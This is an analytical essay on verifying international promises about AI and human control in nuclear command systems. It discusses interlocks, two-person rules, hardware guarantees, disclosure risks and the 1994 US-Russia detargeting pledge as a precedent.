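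The last obstacle to verification is access to the command systems. Shanahan reports that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, and that many conventional networks feed into them. Russia has been unwilling even to let Americans into its warhead storage sites, and neither government is likely to let the other inspect the computers that would carry its launch orders.

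### Four claims a state might make

The claim that a command system contains no AI is the hardest to support. Lin points out that staff in nuclear commands almost certainly write reports with word processors that use AI to suggest how to finish a word. Negotiators would have to exclude such trivial cases before inspectors could begin. Inspectors could then look for specialised AI chips. Mittelsteadt considers this less intrusive than reading code but suitable only as a first check, because ordinary processors can run AI too. Inspectors might also miss a model that runs in another building and whose output appears in a warning report.

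A claim that AI performs only certain named tasks requires less access to verify. Mittelsteadt would divide a military system into closed parts, where inspectors assume that AI controls everything, and open parts, where they can examine the code and hardware. On an armed drone, the part that releases weapons would be open and the part that manages fuel could stay closed. Inspectors would trace the source of the release command. If it could come from a closed part, they could not rule out that AI had sent it. Mittelsteadt expects that engineers could not easily separate the parts of many existing systems, so the method would work best on new ones.

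Officials can more easily provide evidence that a person must authorise a launch than that a program is absent, because they can demonstrate the person's actions. Written orders, keys, codes, staffing and training would all count as evidence. The governments would first have to agree on what to check. SIPRI notes that each country has its own understanding of "human control", and some may accept a person who only supervises a system that acts by itself.

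Exercise records would be better evidence than keys and codes, which would not show that the person has enough time and information to judge. The records could show how long officers had to decide, whether they saw the original sensor data and how often they rejected false warnings planted by the organisers. But rare failures are hard to rule out. If officers rejected all 20 planted warnings, an analyst could say with 95 per cent confidence only that their failure rate was below about 14 per cent. Bringing that figure down to 1 per cent would take 300 tests without a failure. Officers are also calmer in a drill than they would be if they feared for their families, and no government would let a rival test its president.

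### What the two sides could show each other

Published doctrine and procedures are the easiest evidence to obtain. They show what a government wants others to believe, and they give legislators, journalists and former officers a text to compare with what they know. This works better in the United States than in Russia, where fewer people could safely report a discrepancy. A joint statement has similar limits. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a speaker counts the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi as a diplomatic success because both countries published the same sentence, but calls it evidence of shared intent rather than an agreement.

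Meetings between officers who operate nuclear systems could add detail. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes voluntary exchanges on national principles for human control, notice of exercises with autonomous systems, and a procedure for communicating about AI incidents. Officers could ask their counterparts what happens if a sensor fails or one officer refuses to act, and even vague or contradictory answers would be informative. But an honest answer could still be wrong, because launch officers may not know how software produced a warning they received.

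A host could also demonstrate its procedures on equipment that is not in service, such as a training console. Inspectors could try to send a test message without the required person and see whether the machine blocked it. They would learn whether the design works, but not whether operational command posts use it.

Physical interlocks are the most promising subject for such a demonstration, because inspectors can examine a switch without reading code. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, mentions two kinds. One is a "data diode", a link whose hardware lets information travel in only one direction, so an AI system that analyses intelligence could send data to the command system but receive nothing back. The other is a mechanical lock with two keys. According to the same report, the three governments were holding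 discussions on the sidelines of the Shenzhen summit about an agreement on human control. The declaration their leaders released there, which Xinhua published in full, does not mention AI.

Common test standards would cover the quality of the software. In 2024 the Arms Control Association suggested that Russia, the United States and China could agree on confidence-building measures for testing AI. Each could, for example, promise to test its warning software against training tapes, unfamiliar rockets and deliberate deception. A declared pass mark would be hard to confirm without the test data, but those data would help an enemy find inputs that fool the software.

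Incident reports are good evidence only of incidents that the other side has also observed. A year without reports could mean that no incidents occurred or that officials hid them.

### Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements

Researchers have recently developed much more technical methods, but mostly for large civilian data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six. Three would monitor AI chips, using security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, or sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues designed this system for thousands of advanced chips running for months, and they acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military purpose. A program that sorts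 sensor data, for example, could need only small-scale AI.

Other proposals have similar gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to track specialised AI chips but leaves out ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as possible today, but labour-intensive and unable to be continuous. It also cites a finding that the most demanding kind of audit is not yet feasible. Such an audit would involve short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware samples and constant monitoring for deception.

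Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, come closest to the nuclear problem. They propose attaching a second processor to an AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, to certify what the chip has done or block forbidden uses. A country might use this to show that its drones need a person's approval. But the owner could stop certifying at any moment, and in a war might replace the whole chip if the device blocked forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie call the military application "still quite speculative", partly because nobody has worked out how to turn arms control commitments into rules a chip can check.

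The plan for detecting sabotaged devices would be less effective when few devices are involved. Inspectors would examine about one finished device in 1,000. If a factory had secretly altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A command system might need only five devices, and if all five were altered, the chance of catching at least one would be 0.5 per cent.

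### Checking a two-person rule

Suppose Washington and Moscow each promised that nobody could send a launch order without a second person acting. The rule would cover transmitting the order, not the president's decision. In each command post, two officers would turn keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both. Each key would close half of a circuit, and the transmitter would have power only when both halves were closed. This hypothetical example uses Mittelsteadt's method of tracing a command back to a human source.

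| Evidence | What an inspector could learn | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | The rule exists and each officer has a role | A secret exception for wartime |
| Separate interviews with officers | Whether their accounts of the routine agree | Anything the officers do not know |
| Demonstration on a spare console | One key fails and two succeed | Whether working posts use the same console |
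| Cables at a disused post | No other route to that transmitter | A bypass at a working post |
| Fingerprint of the transmitter's code | Whether the code has changed since the last visit | Code on a machine that nobody declared |

The fingerprint in the last row is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a program's code. Changing even one line of the code produces a very different string, and working backwards from the string to the code is impractical. An inspector could therefore keep a record of secret software without copying it. The inspector would still need to trust that the machine had calculated the hash from the code it was running.

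An inspector could disprove the promise more easily than prove it. If one key was enough to send a test message, or two officers described different routines, the inspector would have good reason to doubt the host. If everything worked, the inspector would know about only one route on one day, while the promise covers every route, including any undeclared reserve transmitter in a bunker. A computer could also use a small relay to imitate both keys.

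People who work with the system might reveal some kinds of cheating. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are well suited to rules that plainly affect most employees' daily work. A two-person rule is one example, and many launch officers would notice if their country abandoned it. But only a few engineers would need to know about a hidden relay, and officials could choose them for their loyalty.

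Even perfect compliance would not show that the human judgement was sound, since the president could have given the order because of a false warning. *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, from Kimball's Arms Control Association, makes the more general point that the human-in-the-loop principle is necessary but "woefully insufficient".

### The security cost of disclosure

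An attacker trying to prevent retaliation could use much of the same evidence. If the attacker knew that a transmitter needed two officers in one room, it could try to isolate that room or cut the circuit. Mittelsteadt accepts that greater openness increases the risk of cyberattack but argues that a small loss of security in one area can bring a gain in another. That trade is reasonable for a drone but much harder to accept for nuclear command, where a weakness could threaten a country's whole ability to retaliate.

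Some of his tools for checking a system between inspections would also be unacceptable in a command post, because a foreign device that monitors a nuclear command computer and transmits the results would look very much like a spying device. One tool regularly calculates the hash and broadcasts it to the other side. Another measures the faint electromagnetic radiation that a computer gives off when it runs code.

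Joint manufacture would not solve the problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification, and that the device would lock if the two outputs did not match. In a data centre, this would protect both sides from a hidden flaw, but in nuclear command, either Russia or the United States could stop the other's launch order by making the processor it had built give the wrong answer.

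Governments could reduce the security risk of verification by disclosing only what an enemy could not exploit, though this would also weaken the evidence. The design of a mechanical key switch is less sensitive than the location of the room that houses it or the path of its cable. A disused command post is safer to show than a working one, as long as its replacement does not share its weaknesses.

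Secrecy also carries risks. Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a rival is putting AI into nuclear command could be destabilising. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, reports that non-nuclear states make a similar argument, because governments tend to fear the worst when they cannot check how far their rivals have gone.

### Could an unverified promise still hold?

Supporters of a norm on human control reply that states have a selfish reason to keep it. Secretly building extra missiles may give a government an advantage over its rival, but secretly letting software launch them risks starting a nuclear war the government did not choose. This reasoning supports the argument in *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a report from the scientists' organisation Pugwash, that difficulty with verification should not delay agreement on core norms, including that AI must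 never make the final decision. An article in War on the Rocks adds that the five recognised nuclear powers could make a joint declaration without giving up any capability, and revise it as technology changes.

The selfish reason weakens when leaders fear a disarming strike, because they may then worry more about being unable to retaliate than about an accident. Suppose *s* is the chance of such a strike during a crisis, *r* the amount by which automatic launch raises the chance of retaliating after one, and *V* the value leaders place on being able to retaliate. Let *a* be the added chance of an accidental launch and *C* its cost. Leaders who compared only these risks would automate if

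*s* × *r* × *V* > *a* × *C*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that automation would raise the chance of retaliating after a disarming strike by 50 percentage points but add a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, and that leaders considered an accident ten times as bad as failing to retaliate. They would automate if they put the chance of a disarming strike above 2 per cent. In a calm year they might put it far lower, but in a crisis, with enemy drones near their missile bases, they might put it at 10 per cent. The same leaders could therefore sincerely support the norm and later abandon it.

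An automatic system deters an attack only if the enemy knows about it, and a government that advertised one would reveal that it had broken its promise. This offers some protection against cheating, but leaders may also want such a system for their own reassurance, and they could build one without ever announcing it.

Governments have less self-interest in keeping limits on AI in warning and planning. Military leaders expect such software to make them faster and better informed, so even in peacetime a government might break a promise not to use it, and would believe that doing so improved safety.

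### The detargeting pledge of 1994

The United States and Russia have already made an unverified promise about the settings of their nuclear weapons. In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would "detarget" their strategic missiles by 30 May. According to the official text in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), this would be the first time in nearly half a century that the two countries did not operate their nuclear forces day to day as if they were adversaries.

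When the United States detargeted its strategic missiles, three of the four types, the Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper, carried no target data, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The computers of the older Minuteman III needed a constant reference to stay aligned, so the Air Force set those missiles to target the open ocean. Crews could restore the original targets within seconds to minutes. According to Waller's critical chronology, *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative* (1997), the head of Russia's missile forces, Igor Sergeyev, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in January 1995 that he could retarget and launch most of his missiles within minutes.

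*Strategic Detargeting*, in The Moscow Times, reported that neither government let outside observers confirm that it had detargeted its missiles. The article still said the pledge made an accidental nuclear war less likely, because a missile that escaped control would not be aimed at the other country. *Nukes Without Targets*, also in The Moscow Times, acknowledged that some observers considered the pledge symbolic and "totally unverifiable", but expected it to affect military planning.

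In May 1997 Yeltsin unexpectedly extended Russia's detargeting pledge to all NATO members. He seemed at first to promise to remove the warheads from the missiles, but his aides corrected him, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers Confusing Detargeting Pledge* (1997). Russia would instead erase the targeting programs and load "zero flight missions". The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, noted that Russia already had such arrangements with the United States, Britain and France, so only NATO's non-nuclear members gained anything new.

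Like detargeting, a promise about AI would concern settings that outsiders cannot see. Detargeting was easy to keep because it required almost no sacrifice in peacetime and crews could reverse it when they needed to. A promise of human authorisation matters most in a crisis, when leaders have the strongest reason to break it. They could change a software setting almost at once. Physical interlocks would help because, if engineers had to visit each command post to install a bypass, leaders could not abandon the rule in the few minutes after a warning.

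The American government also oversold detargeting. In December 1994 Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, said that Russian missiles no longer targeted American cities or citizens. This may have been true, but he did not mention how quickly Russia could aim them again. A president who announced that AI could never launch a nuclear weapon might also be telling the truth, but the public could wrongly conclude that AI could no longer help cause a nuclear war.
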